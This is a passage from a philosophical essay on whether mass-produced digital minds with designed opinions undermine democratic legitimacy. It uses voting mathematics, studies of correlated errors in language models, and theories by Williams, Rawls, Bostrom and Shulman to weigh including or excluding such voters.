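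Standing is vulnerable in two ways. The people who write the rules can admit only their allies, or someone else can change who satisfies the rules without rewriting them. In Baum's starkest example, a country kills everyone who disagrees with it. If the rule counts everyone now alive, the killings change the result without breaking the rule.

Creating people works in the opposite direction. Baum mentions Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilisation of particular groups in many countries. These methods take decades, whereas mass-producing artificial minds might require only copying software onto new hardware. He adds that a single cyberattack might alter the values of many minds of the same type. An outsider could then take over a constituency someone else had manufactured, unless its members were as well protected as Nora.

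Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that shifts the combined result towards what the actor wants. Ethics teaching and the campaign for women's suffrage both count, so calling the actions of Nora's company manipulation doesn't show that they were wrong. Baum argues that we need a separate standard to tell good manipulations from bad ones, and that it cannot come from society's combined values, because manipulation changes them. In the referendum, for example, a majority of the enlarged electorate would presumably say, if asked, that they were happy with the tax cut.

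### What copies do to a majority's judgement

Manufactured voters can make an electorate worse at finding the truth, even if nobody minds who made them. The formula behind Condorcet's jury theorem lets us work out by how much. For an odd number n of independent voters, each right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

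where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

If 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, an average of 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer voters are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average. By the formula, the majority is right 97.9 per cent of the time.

Now add 20 digital minds that are copies of one another. They are also right 60 per cent of the time, but they share a single judgement, so either all 20 are right or all 20 are wrong. There are 121 voters, and 61 make a majority. If the copies are right, only 41 of the original voters need to be right too, which is almost certain. If the copies are wrong, 61 of the original voters need to be right, and the probability of that is only 51.1 per cent. The majority's accuracy is therefore

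0.6 × 0.99997 + 0.4 × 0.511 = 0.804,

or 80.4 per cent. The electorate has grown and no member is less competent than before, but it is wrong more than nine times as often. Twenty more independent voters would have raised its accuracy to 98.7 per cent. If the 20 minds were copies of one of the original 101 voters, the figure would fall a little further, to 78.5 per cent.

Copies that were wiser than humans would solve this problem only if they were very wise. In this example, their shared judgement must be right about 96 per cent of the time to avoid making the majority less reliable. A copy that was right 90 per cent of the time would be a far better judge than any of the humans, but adding the copies would still make the majority less reliable.

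The same thing can happen on the scale of a country. If a million people are independently right 51 per cent of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right. But if 50,000 minds with one shared judgement also vote, the majority is right only when those minds are. If the people were right 53 per cent of the time, about 530,000 of them would be right and a majority would need only 525,001 votes, so they would nearly always outvote the 50,000 minds when those minds were wrong.

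### How many voters a bloc is worth

Most correlated voters are not exact copies. A common way to measure the loss comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If n voters have an average correlation r between their votes, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation r between votes is 0, one person's vote doesn't help predict another's, and n voters are worth n independent voters. If r is 1, they all vote the same way and are worth only one. For values in between, the effective number of independent voters never exceeds 1/r, however many voters there are. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, whose votes are worth those of about ten independent members.

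The formula describes how much a group's share of votes for one side will vary by chance, and it can mislead as a measure of accuracy. In the example with 20 copies, only 190 of the 7,260 pairs of voters are copies of each other, so the average correlation is about 0.026 and the effective number is 29. But 29 independent voters would be right 86.4 per cent of the time, and this electorate is right only 80.4 per cent of the time, about as often as 17 independent voters, because all the correlation is in one bloc and the average doesn't reflect that.

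Correlation between votes doesn't always limit how accurate a majority can be. *Odds Law* proves that this depends on how far the shared influence can lower voters' chances of being right. Suppose bad weather lowers everyone's chance from 65 to 55 per cent. The majority in a large enough electorate will still almost always be right. If bad weather lowers the chance to 45 per cent, the majority in a large electorate will almost always be wrong on bad-weather days, and adding voters makes this worse. A designer who sets voters' opinions is an extreme case, because a mistaken choice can lower their chance of being right to roughly zero.

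### How much power a bloc has

A question about a tax may have no right answer, only people who gain and people who lose. The jury theorem doesn't apply then, and what matters is who gets their way. The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose, in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf, in 1965, proposed measuring a voter's power by the probability of being decisive, meaning that the result would change if that voter switched sides. This power can differ a good deal from the voter's share of the votes. If three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 votes, any two of them form a majority, so all three are equally powerful.

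Suppose a million people vote yes or no as if each had tossed a fair coin. Their choices mostly cancel out, and the gap between yes and no has a standard deviation of only 1,000 votes. If 2,000 more voters who always vote together join them, this bloc loses only when the others go against it by more than 2,000 votes. It therefore wins about 97.7 per cent of the time with 0.2 per cent of the votes.

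Joining the bloc doesn't make its members more powerful. Together they are decisive about 95 per cent of the time. That is roughly 1,200 times as often as a single voter in that electorate, but they have 2,000 times as many votes. If one person decided how the bloc would vote, the gain in power goes to that person.

Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi objected in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004) that real voters don't behave like independent coin tosses. If they did, each side would get between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent of the vote in about 95 per cent of two-way contests among a million voters. They found far fewer close results in large American and European electorates than the coin-toss model predicts. A recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, so their choices don't cancel out. They concluded that the chance of casting a decisive vote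 is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, not to its square root.

The two assumptions give very different results. Suppose the yes share among a million humans averages 50 per cent but varies between referendums with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The table compares how often a bloc of yes voters would win under each assumption.

| Voters added as a bloc | If humans vote by coin toss | If the human yes share varies by five points |
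|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 97.7% | 50.8% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 54.0% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 69.1% |
| 200,000 | Almost 100% | 97.7% |

Under the second assumption, a bloc needs 200,000 votes to have the same effect as 2,000 votes under the first. Gelman and his co-authors are right that a tiny bloc cannot expect to dominate ordinary elections.

Their objection is less reassuring when someone can make voters to order. A trade union can't adjust its membership to fit the polls, but Nora's company could. If polls show the tax cut losing by 40,000 votes, the company needs 40,001 new voters, plus some extra in case the polls are wrong. It could also wait for a close contest, or place its voters in marginal constituencies, as the Anti-Corn Law League did with its freeholders. Real elections are more predictable than coin tosses, which would help the company decide how many voters to make.

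### How alike today's models are

Research on language models gives some reason to doubt that digital voters from rival companies would correct one another's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

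Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and they may tempt people too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, often because one option was attractive but mistaken. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not show which one.

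Kohli (2026) makes a rough comparison with people in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the one most of 100 human annotators had given. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent for simulated independent models with the same individual error patterns. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

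Kohli ran similar tests on two other sets of questions, and estimated that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across all three sets. So people's errors are correlated too, though less than the models'. The comparison may favor people, since it treats the same annotators' majority view as the correct answer. It also has people judge short sentences in isolation, without the shared newspapers and friends that affect their votes.

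Other measurements support this but deserve more caution. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports, from 28 models and four tasks, that models often err on the same cases. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation comes from the measure itself, which subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that on creative tasks, which have no right answers, models' responses resemble one another much more than people's responses do.

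Having the same developer explains little of the similarity in models' errors. In the collection of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. In the smaller collection, the difference was about 2 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini at 0.60, came from different developers. Overlapping training text is a likely cause, which also fits the similar rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models.

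Presumably nobody at these companies chose the shared mistakes. If digital minds inherited them, voters made by ten designers might judge hardly more independently than voters made by one. But no single designer among the ten could have decided the result by choosing differently. Correlated votes are therefore poor evidence that one designer controlled them.

Extra votes can still be valuable when the voters share an origin. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers sorted speakers at city council meetings using the same underlying model but different inputs. Their majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three alone. Digital minds from one company might likewise improve a decision if they led different lives and noticed different things.

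### People vote in blocs too

Miners, pensioners and members of the same church often vote alike, and no democracy counts each group's ballots as a single vote. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among copied human minds, one participant compared the copies to families that act together as clans, but expected this tendency to act together to become far stronger among minds that could design their own descendants.

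A deeper reply is that people get votes because they live under the laws and have interests at stake, or because refusing someone a vote would treat her as an inferior, not because their opinions are informative. Two sisters who read the same newspaper and agree about everything still get one vote each, and nobody thinks the second sister should have to prove that her errors are independent of the first one's.

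Given this reply, the effective-number formula can't show that Nora and the other digital voters deserve one vote between them if they all meet the conditions for membership. The formula measures how much information their votes provide, but a higher tax on computing would hurt each of the 50,000 minds. Someone who values democracy mainly because it produces good decisions could still worry about admitting them, but would have to worry about the sisters as well.

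But the reply doesn't address the concern about power. One way to measure that power is to count the votes that would have changed if one person or company had chosen differently. Suppose the leader of a union with 50,000 members had recommended a different candidate. Some members would have followed the advice, others would have ignored it, and a few might have left the union. If Nora's company had wanted a higher computing tax when it designed its voters, all 50,000 would have voted the other way. It could also have made 100,000 of them. The union leader never had that much influence over the result. Whether a result that depends so heavily on one choice can be legitimate is a separate question.

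### Copies, shared values and varied minds

The size of the problem depends on how similar the manufactured voters are, and on which questions.

Exact copies are the simplest case. When first made, they will presumably vote the same way on everything, so their combined votes reflect only one voter's judgement. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly finds that perfectly correlated models gain nothing from voting. But copies can diverge. Schwitzgebel describes a scientist who duplicates herself, after which one of the two works late in the laboratory and the other raises their child. Their memories, habits and values gradually become different, and after twenty years they might disagree about most things. Treating them as one voter would then make little sense. However, a participant in *Ideas wanted* warned that makers could design minds not to diverge.

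Nora's group of 50,000 shares only one designed value. They vote together on the computing tax, but on schools they may be as independent as anyone else, and their extra votes could make the majority more reliable. This works best in referendums, because in a general election people choose between parties that take positions on many issues at once. If the tax matters most to Nora, she will vote for whichever party promises to cut it, and her vote will also help decide school policy. The company would then influence school policy without having considered it.

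The hardest case is a company that makes its minds different from one another. Schwitzgebel notes that random or directed variation blurs the line between duplicating a mind and creating a new one. Suppose the company gives its voters different temperaments, interests and opinions, but creates them so that each has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the tax cut. About 30,000 of the 50,000 would vote for the cut, and it would fail by roughly 540,000 votes to 510,000. The company has less power over each voter than before, so it needs more voters to pass the cut. With 250,000 such minds, about 150,000 would vote for it and 100,000 against, and it would pass by about 630,000 to 620,000.

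No two of these minds would look suspicious, and an official who searched for copies, or for groups that always agreed, would find neither. Given the 60 per cent setting, their votes are independent of one another. The votes are correlated only when we take into account that the company could have chosen a different setting. Suppose an outsider thinks it was equally likely to choose 60 or 40 per cent. For that outsider, the correlation between any two of the votes is just 0.04, but the effective number of 50,000 such voters is about 25.

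A government could instead require makers to produce voters with diverse political opinions. But someone would have to decide which opinions to include and in what proportions. A participant in *Ideas wanted* objected to a similar idea, arguing that a government that made new minds vote differently from their originals might as well abolish voting and set the policy itself.

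## Does democratic legitimacy require voters without a single author?

If Nora's company had designed its voters to oppose the tax cut, the cut would have failed by 570,000 votes to 480,000. It passed by 530,000 to 520,000 because one company chose one opinion. Many people would doubt that such a result gives a government the right to cut the tax, but they might disagree about what is wrong with it. Their objections suggest four requirements that an electorate might have to meet before its decisions are legitimate:

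1. No voter's values had a single controlling author.
2. Nobody can now control a voter.
3. No one authored a decisive share of the electorate.
4. Every voter can revise their values.

### Four electorates

We can try these requirements on the company's 50,000 voters and on three other electorates.

The founder of a closed commune decided everything that 300 children read and heard about politics. Those children are now adults in a town where the other voters oppose a new road by 4,900 to 4,800. All 300 vote for it, so it passes by 5,100 to 4,900.

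In another country, all one million voters are human, and one ministry of education wrote every textbook they used at school. They reject the tax cut by 520,000 to 480,000.

The last electorate is the same as the original, except that the company assigns each of its 50,000 digital minds a view on the tax by lottery.

| Electorate | No voter has a single author | Nobody controls a voter now | No one authored a decisive share | Every voter can revise |
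|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's voters | Broken | Met | Broken | Met, though revision may be slow |
| Commune | Arguably broken | Met only if the founder can't punish them | Arguably broken in this vote | Mostly met, at a cost |
| Ministry | Arguably broken | Met | Depends on what "authored" means | Mostly met |
| Lottery | Met | Met | Depends on the odds | Met |

A rule against voters with a single author has implausible results. Suppose the company had made Nora and nobody else. Her opinion would have the same author as before, but the cut would fail by 520,000 votes to 480,001, and it would be odd to call that result illegitimate because of her ballot. The rule would also disqualify the commune's children, whom democracies allow to vote. One could reply that the founder did not fully control their values, since he could not choose their temperaments, but then the rule would disqualify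 the children on whom his teaching worked best and let the others vote.

The rule is also easy to evade. A lottery with even odds would let the human majority win, but the company sets the odds. If each mind has an 89 per cent chance of favouring the cut, the cut fails by about 1,000 votes, and at 91 per cent it passes by about as many. Chance would rarely move the margin by more than 400 votes, so the company can decide the referendum by adjusting the odds, without choosing any particular voter's opinion.

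A rule against present control is much easier to defend. If the commune's founder can throw people out of their homes for voting the wrong way, the town can protect them with a secret ballot and leave their opinions alone. But this rule can't explain what is wrong with the company's 50,000 voters, because nobody controls them.

Many human voters would fail a requirement that everyone be able to revise their values. A man of eighty who has always voted for one party, and would do so whatever it did, still gets a ballot. A better reason to care about revision concerns the electorate as a whole. People who lose a vote can usually hope to persuade enough others to win the next one. If the 50,000 could never change their minds, opponents of the cut would need more than 52.5 per cent of the human vote every time the question came up. This heavy burden exists only because so many designed voters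 are on one side.

The remaining requirement, that no one authored a decisive share of the electorate, comes closest to the problem but is too broad. Taken literally, it would make every country with a national curriculum illegitimate. Different textbooks would have had to change only 20,001 people's votes to reverse the result on the tax. But nobody at the ministry could have known twenty years earlier that the vote would happen or which lesson would decide it. Rain on polling day can also change a close result, and nobody thinks that rain has political power. So "authored" should mean that someone could have picked the result fairly reliably by choosing differently. An ordinary ministry can't do that, though one that drilled every pupil in the governing party's right to rule might. The commune's founder is somewhere in between, since he had a good chance of swinging a close local vote but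 had to choose his teaching long before anyone proposed the road.

Whether a share is decisive also depends on how everyone else votes. If the humans had rejected the cut by 560,000 to 440,000, the company's 50,000 voters would have lost, by 560,000 to 490,000. It would be strange if those voters made an electorate illegitimate only when the vote was close, so it is better to ask before the vote how much one author could change the chances of each result.

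The requirement should also cover people who select voters without shaping their opinions. The landowner chose which opinions the town would contain by bringing in families who already opposed the land tax.

A harder case is an industry of fifty companies that each make 1,000 voters who favour the cut. If any one company had made its voters oppose the cut instead, the cut would still have passed, by 529,000 to 521,000. So no single company is decisive, but together they reversed the human majority. If they agreed on this plan, we can treat them as one author. If they didn't, the result looks more like the familiar advantage of a rich industry over everyone else. That is a serious problem for political equality, but requiring that voters not have a single author doesn't solve it.

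### Equal votes and equal power

On a purely procedural view of democracy, a decision is legitimate because a fair procedure produced it, regardless of what the voters wanted or how they came to want it. Part of the appeal comes from the mathematician Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, with two options, majority rule is the only method that always yields a win or a tie, treats all voters and both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Anyone who discounts Nora's ballot because of where her preferences came from no longer treats all voters alike.

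But the theorem takes the list of voters as given and concerns only how to count their votes. Someone who cares only about fair procedures can still object when a company adds 50,000 voters to the list, without asking why any of them wants a lower tax.

In other theories, legitimacy requires more than a fair count. The philosopher David Estlund notes that people who value democracy for something other than its results commonly speak of a right to equal power over political outcomes, or to social arrangements without hierarchy. In Thomas Christiano's version, everyone's interests matter equally, but people judge what is fair partly from their own position, so anyone who has to rely on other people's judgement is likely to lose out. Each person therefore needs an equal say, and must be able to see that the state treats them as an equal. This is a reason to count Nora's vote, since the tax falls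 on something she needs, and also to object to the company, whose owners furthered their own interests through 50,000 votes that hardly any other citizen could have afforded to create.

Kolodny (2014) argues in *Rule Over None II* that democracy matters because it helps people live together as social equals, with nobody standing above anybody else, and not because it gives people what they want or realises a kind of self-government. If he is right, we can object to the referendum without settling whether Nora's preference is fully her own. The company's owners had a power over their fellow citizens that those citizens did not have over them. This power was indirect, because it worked through voters who then made up their own minds, but shaping the conditions under which other people decide can still put someone above them.

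Jean-Jacques Rousseau made an older version of this complaint in *The Social Contract* (1762). He argued that when citizens form factions, each faction in effect casts one vote, however many members it has. If one faction outweighs all the rest, its private opinion replaces the general will. He wanted a state to have either no factions or a great many of similar size. By his count, Nora's group of 50,000 casts one vote on the tax but perhaps 50,000 on schools.

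Rousseau's complaint about factions also applies to trade unions and political parties, and modern democracies could hardly function without them. But the objection to the company is stronger, because the company, unlike a party or union leader, never had to persuade its voters of anything. That objection concerns the company's power and gives no reason to merge the 50,000 ballots into one.

Philip Pettit's republican theory supports the rule against present control. As Aytac (2022) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, on this theory anyone who holds arbitrary power over people dominates them, even without using it. So a landlord who could evict his tenant over her vote dominates her even if he agrees with her. Nora's company doesn't dominate Nora in this way, because it can no longer do anything to her. But if it can keep making voters whenever it likes, it may dominate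 everyone else.

### Whether a designer without control still has power

The company gave up control of its voters before the referendum, so in one sense it no longer had power over the result. Power over a result normally includes being able to change one's mind. If the owners had decided the day before the vote that they wanted a higher tax, they could only have campaigned for it like anyone else.

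But people can settle an outcome and then lose the ability to change it. Suppose a landowner's will forbids his heirs ever to sell the family estate. After his death he can't direct anyone, but his wish may still decide what happens to the land eighty years later. Many legal systems limit how long such conditions can last, partly because the living can't argue with the person who set them. A parliament can repeal laws passed by politicians who have since died, but it has no similar way to remove 50,000 citizens whose preferences someone designed.

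The company exercised power when it chose its digital voters' opinion, but it no longer held that power when they voted. How much this matters depends on what we think democracy is for. If its purpose is social equality among people who live together, the objection to the company's choice weakens once the company has dissolved and its owners have died, because nobody is left to hold a higher status than anyone else. The objection remains if democracy is meant to give citizens equal power over common decisions, because a defunct company's choice still counts for more than the choices of thousands of living people.

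In practice, the company's ability to make new voters may matter more. If it can create another 50,000 before the next referendum, it has power over that referendum, even though it has renounced all control over Nora. It may also have power over politicians who worry about how it would design those voters.

So legitimacy doesn't seem to require that each voter lack a single author. A requirement that nobody be able to choose the result by choosing who the voters will be or what they will want is still consistent with these cases. So is the rule against present control, but that is a separate protection, which the company's voters already have.

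### Acceptance that power has produced

The 50,000 voters decided a question about a tax. Designed approval causes a further problem if the voters are approving the system of power itself. *Manipulation in Politics*, an overview of the subject, describes manipulation as a serious problem for democracies because it appears to undermine the consent their legitimacy depends on.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), held that a state must offer a justification of its power to everyone over whom it claims authority. Otherwise its rule is only successful force. But rulers can train people to accept them, so acceptance alone can't make their rule legitimate. Williams therefore proposed the critical theory principle, which says that a person's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

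Aytac explains the principle as a ban on circular reasoning. A state that brainwashes people through its own media and then cites their loyalty as proof of its authority has used its power to justify its power. Compulsory schooling can serve the same purpose, and the state can enforce it by threatening parents who keep their children at home. The ministry in the example would have this problem if its textbooks taught pupils that the government must never lose office, but arithmetic lessons would not make the pupils' later support for the state circular.

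Williams thought the principle was sound but admitted that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" acceptance. He also held that political convictions are largely products of past historical conditions, and did not think people should abandon theirs for that reason. So he needed a way to distinguish ordinary influence from influence that disqualifies acceptance.

One test is whether people would still accept their rulers as legitimate if they were not subject to force. Newey discusses this question in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* and warns that a disposition to accept a regime may be a product of power. The test works well for a frightened tenant, but a mind designed to believe sincerely in its designers' right to rule could pass too easily, because it would keep that belief without being forced. We could ask instead what the mind would have believed if nobody had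 designed it to approve, but there may be no answer, because a different design would have produced a different mind.

An earlier formulation, which Aytac quotes from Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness*, suits designed minds better. If someone learns that her sole reason for accepting a moral claim is that somebody's power made her accept it, she has no reason to go on accepting it. This applies only if she has no other reason. Suppose Nora discovers that the company taught her to respect the courts. She can probably find reasons to respect them that don't depend on the company, such as the protection they give her. If the company also taught her that it has a right to make as many voters as it likes, she may look for another reason to believe this and find none.

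Aytac thinks the principle is too broad as a test of whether a state dominates its subjects. Someone might accept her government's authority because its power over third parties is part of an identity she values. The state's power would then have produced her acceptance without anyone coercing her. A designer who shapes a mind before it exists likewise threatens nobody, so engineered consent may not be a sign of domination. But Aytac reads the principle as a standard for how people form beliefs. By that standard, engineered consent is circular even without coercion, so it can't justify the power that produced it.

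The principle doesn't apply to Nora's vote on the tax, because she was judging a policy, not accepting anyone's authority. It would apply to a referendum on whether the company may keep making voters, if the 50,000 voted yes because the company had designed them to.

### A majority designed to protect people

Shulman and Bostrom suggest engineering support on a much larger scale. Digital minds might one day vastly outnumber humans, and ordinary democratic principles would then give the digital minds control over welfare payments and property law. Humans could lose nearly everything in a fair vote. Shulman and Bostrom propose that one way to prevent this may be to create a supermajority of digital minds who live very good lives and want to uphold the institutions that protect humans and animals. These minds would also design later generations to share that commitment.

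The best defence of this proposal starts from a compromise. Suppose digital minds can get far more wellbeing than humans can from the same resources. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing would give them everything, while someone who cares only about humans would give them nothing. Shulman and Bostrom consider a policy that gives digital minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. This policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best option by the first person's standard. It may be more than 90 per cent as good by the second person's, because digital minds could create so much wealth that even a tiny share would make humans very rich. People who are unsure which moral view is right, or which side will end up stronger, have good reason to accept such a bargain in advance.

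But according to the argument from safety, the stronger side could break the bargain later. Constitutions can entrench a minority's rights, but only if enough people are willing to uphold them. If humans become a small minority among faster and more capable minds, their only protection may be the motives of those minds.

The defence also relies on the lack of a neutral default. Someone has to give digital minds their first preferences, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing AIs to have specific motivations is not generally wrong. Leaving the matter to competition would not be neutral either. They warn that unregulated evolution among digital minds would override existing electorates' values in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. An electorate of the minds that had copied themselves most would have no single author, but it is hard to see why that would make its decisions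 more legitimate.

These are strong arguments for the protections, but they don't show that the designed majority's approval adds anything. Shulman and Bostrom say that the case for preserving human privileges would be stronger if the digital minds themselves endorsed them. By Williams's principle, the endorsement would not strengthen the case if the people who hold the privileges had produced it. In their later list of propositions, Bostrom and Shulman accept that informed consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests, particularly if someone has engineered the consent. They also advise against making minds whose lives would probably be wretched, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

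*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, an online reply to that list, makes a more basic criticism. The idea of consent developed among creatures that already resented coercion, whereas the makers of a digital mind choose the motivations that determine what it would consent to and what would count as abusing it. In the reply's example, a Senate campaign trains AIs to argue with voters on social media. The candidate loses, but the AIs go on arguing, and silence might feel like suffocation to them. The problem is that their makers gave them a purpose that other people turned out not to want, not that anyone forced them to do work they disliked.

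A designed supermajority could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a country has 1 million humans and 9 million digital minds, and designers made 8 million of the digital minds want to preserve a fixed human share of the land. A century later, every human and the other 1 million digital minds might think the share had become unfair, and they would still lose by 8 million votes to 2 million. Williams observed that a minority view can become mainstream even in the very short term, but this one never could, because the 8 million would design their successors to agree with them. The arrangement also fits poorly with Bostrom and Shulman's own advice to avoid making too many permanent choices early, particularly ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

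Rousseau set out to find legitimate rules of government with "men being taken as they are and laws as they might be". The designers of a supermajority could instead choose the laws first and then make citizens who would like them.

The objection is weaker for some commitments than for others. If designers made the 8 million unwilling to kill or starve humans, those minds could find good reasons for the commitment independent of their design. Many constitutions already try to stop an ordinary majority from removing such protections. A permanent human claim to land or social rank would be much harder to justify to the minds it disadvantaged. Shulman and Bostrom compare preserving human privileges to the support that societies give the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinoceros and the British royal family, but voters can abolish a monarchy if they no longer want it.

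Any designed supermajority would break the requirement that nobody choose the result by choosing the voters. An overwhelming danger to humans might justify an exception for basic protections, but the votes of the designed majority could not justify it.

### Minds that never want a vote

A designer could avoid manufactured votes by creating minds that never want to vote. Emma, the emulated brain in Bradley and Saad's example, is close to such a mind. Her company does not let her form or express political views because it wants a product that will not anger any users.

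The defence is much the same as for the supermajority. Nobody gains votes by making such minds, and humans keep control of their institutions while they learn to live with digital minds. Designers also have to give a mind some attitude to politics, and indifference may look like the most modest choice. If these minds live well and have no unmet wish to take part, it may seem that nobody has grounds for complaint.

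But the lack of a complaint settles very little on Williams's account. He held that a state can owe people a justification even if they never demand one, because its power may have conditioned them to accept its rule. It owes them a justification because it claims authority over them, which implies that resisting would be wrong and not merely unwise. A state makes that claim when it expects Emma to obey its laws. If it also required her company to make her apolitical, it can't treat her silence as acceptance. If the company did so purely for commercial reasons, the state's power did not produce her silence, but the silence is still no evidence that the laws treat her fairly. None of this settles whether leaving her without a vote wrongs her.

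A maker can also decide a vote by making digital minds indifferent to it. Suppose 50,000 of them would have supported the tax cut because they need cheap computing, but their maker gave them no interest in politics. They don't vote, and the cut fails by 520,000 votes to 480,000. The maker has changed the outcome, just as Nora's company did, so a rule against deciding results by designing what voters want must also cover minds designed not to care. A government that relied on revenue from the computing tax would have a motive to require such designs.

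## Would excluding designed minds wrong them?

If nobody should be able to decide a vote by making voters, the simplest remedy would be to exclude designed minds from the electorate. The company's 50,000 designed minds could not vote, and the human majority against the tax cut would stand. But the 50,000 may have a complaint of their own, because they would still live under laws they had no part in making.

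### Emma's interest in having a say

Bradley and Saad describe ten ways a company plausibly wrongs Emma, the emulated brain it trained to have no political views. The last is disenfranchisement. Emma's mind works much like an ordinary adult's, so she seems to have similar interests in politics. She lives under legal, political and economic rules, but she can't vote, own property or choose to sign a binding contract. Rational agents with her capacities have a significant interest in having a say in social arrangements that affect them, so denying her any say plausibly wrongs her.

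This argument doesn't require Emma to want a vote. It would be a poor argument if it did, because the company controls what she wants. When she begins to think it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. The company also couldn't rely on her consent, since she would have to give it before the training that made her willing.

The company might say that Emma's life is good overall and that, realistically, it would otherwise not have created her. Bradley and Saad reply with an example of Schwitzgebel's. Someone who punches a colleague can't justify it by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise, even if she would not have got the rise without him. By the same reasoning, Emma's pleasant life doesn't make up for having no say in the laws.

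The argument is persuasive for a mind as humanlike as Emma's, but it doesn't show how strong her interest in a vote is or what could outweigh it. Emma also has no political opinions, so she poses no threat to other voters, whereas Nora has one that the company chose.

### Whether origin changes moral status

Bostrom and Shulman propose a principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, under which two beings that function alike and have the same experiences have the same moral status, however each came to exist. This rules out defending exclusion on the grounds that Nora matters less than other citizens because a company made her. Under the principle, she has the same moral status as a digital mind that began with no view on the computing tax and, after years of reading and argument, ended up exactly like her. Bostrom and Shulman want such principles mainly to prevent digital minds from becoming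 an abused lower caste.

They also mention two theories of moral status that might create exceptions to principles of this kind. Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, as they do for pets and human babies. Shelly Kagan holds that a human with a severe cognitive disability has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with typical abilities. But in both theories these facts raise a being's status, so neither gives an obvious reason to lower Nora's. Kagan's might even support a higher status for Emma, if her company could easily have left her free to question her values.

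However, Bostrom and Shulman hold that beings with the same status can sometimes be treated differently. A hospital might give a scarce treatment to a younger patient who would benefit more, although an older patient matters just as much. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that practical reasons might similarly justify giving illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This would reduce the incentive to make such copies and lessen the consequences if someone did.

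This allowance is narrower than a rule against designed voters. It covers copies that someone made illegally, and it allows limiting their power, which need not mean removing it. Nora and the others are not described as copies of one another, and their company broke no law in the example. Anyone extending the allowance to them has to show that the practical reasons are just as strong when the maker acted lawfully.

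### Rawls's two moral powers

In *Political Liberalism*, John Rawls looked for principles of justice that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept. He therefore needed an account of citizenship that didn't depend on a theory of the soul or of consciousness. He based it on two capacities, the two moral powers:

- A sense of justice is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them even when breaking them would pay.
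- The capacity for a conception of the good is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what is worth doing and caring about in life.

For Rawls, anyone who has both powers counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice, and nobody else does. Someone without a sense of justice couldn't be relied on to keep to fair terms, and someone without a conception of the good would have nothing to gain from them. People have these powers to different degrees, but everyone above a minimum counts equally, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it.

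Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that a being without experiences could have both powers. They think a sense of justice matters because it makes someone reliable. A citizen who keeps to fair terms only while they suit her will break them when the balance of power changes, whatever she felt about them before. One could test an AI system's reliability by putting it in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't want such tests to be a condition of citizenship, because it would be insulting to make someone prove her fitness when she already behaves like a fellow citizen.

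They also consider the objection, which applies directly to Nora, that a system whose values come from training is not really the author of its own conception of the good. They answer that the two powers already express everything Rawls means by rational autonomy, so a being that has them needs no further independence. They add that education and culture also restrict which ways of life people find appealing. People can still revise their values, often with great effort, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason to think AI systems would be less able to do so.

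This is a version of the parity objection that puts more weight on the ability to revise. Nora would presumably qualify. Her opinion on the computing tax is only a small part of what she cares about, and even if she is slow to change it, she may be able to rethink how she wants to live. She would also have to accept the result when she loses a vote. If she meets both conditions, she is a full and equal member of society on Rawls's account, even though the company chose one of her opinions.

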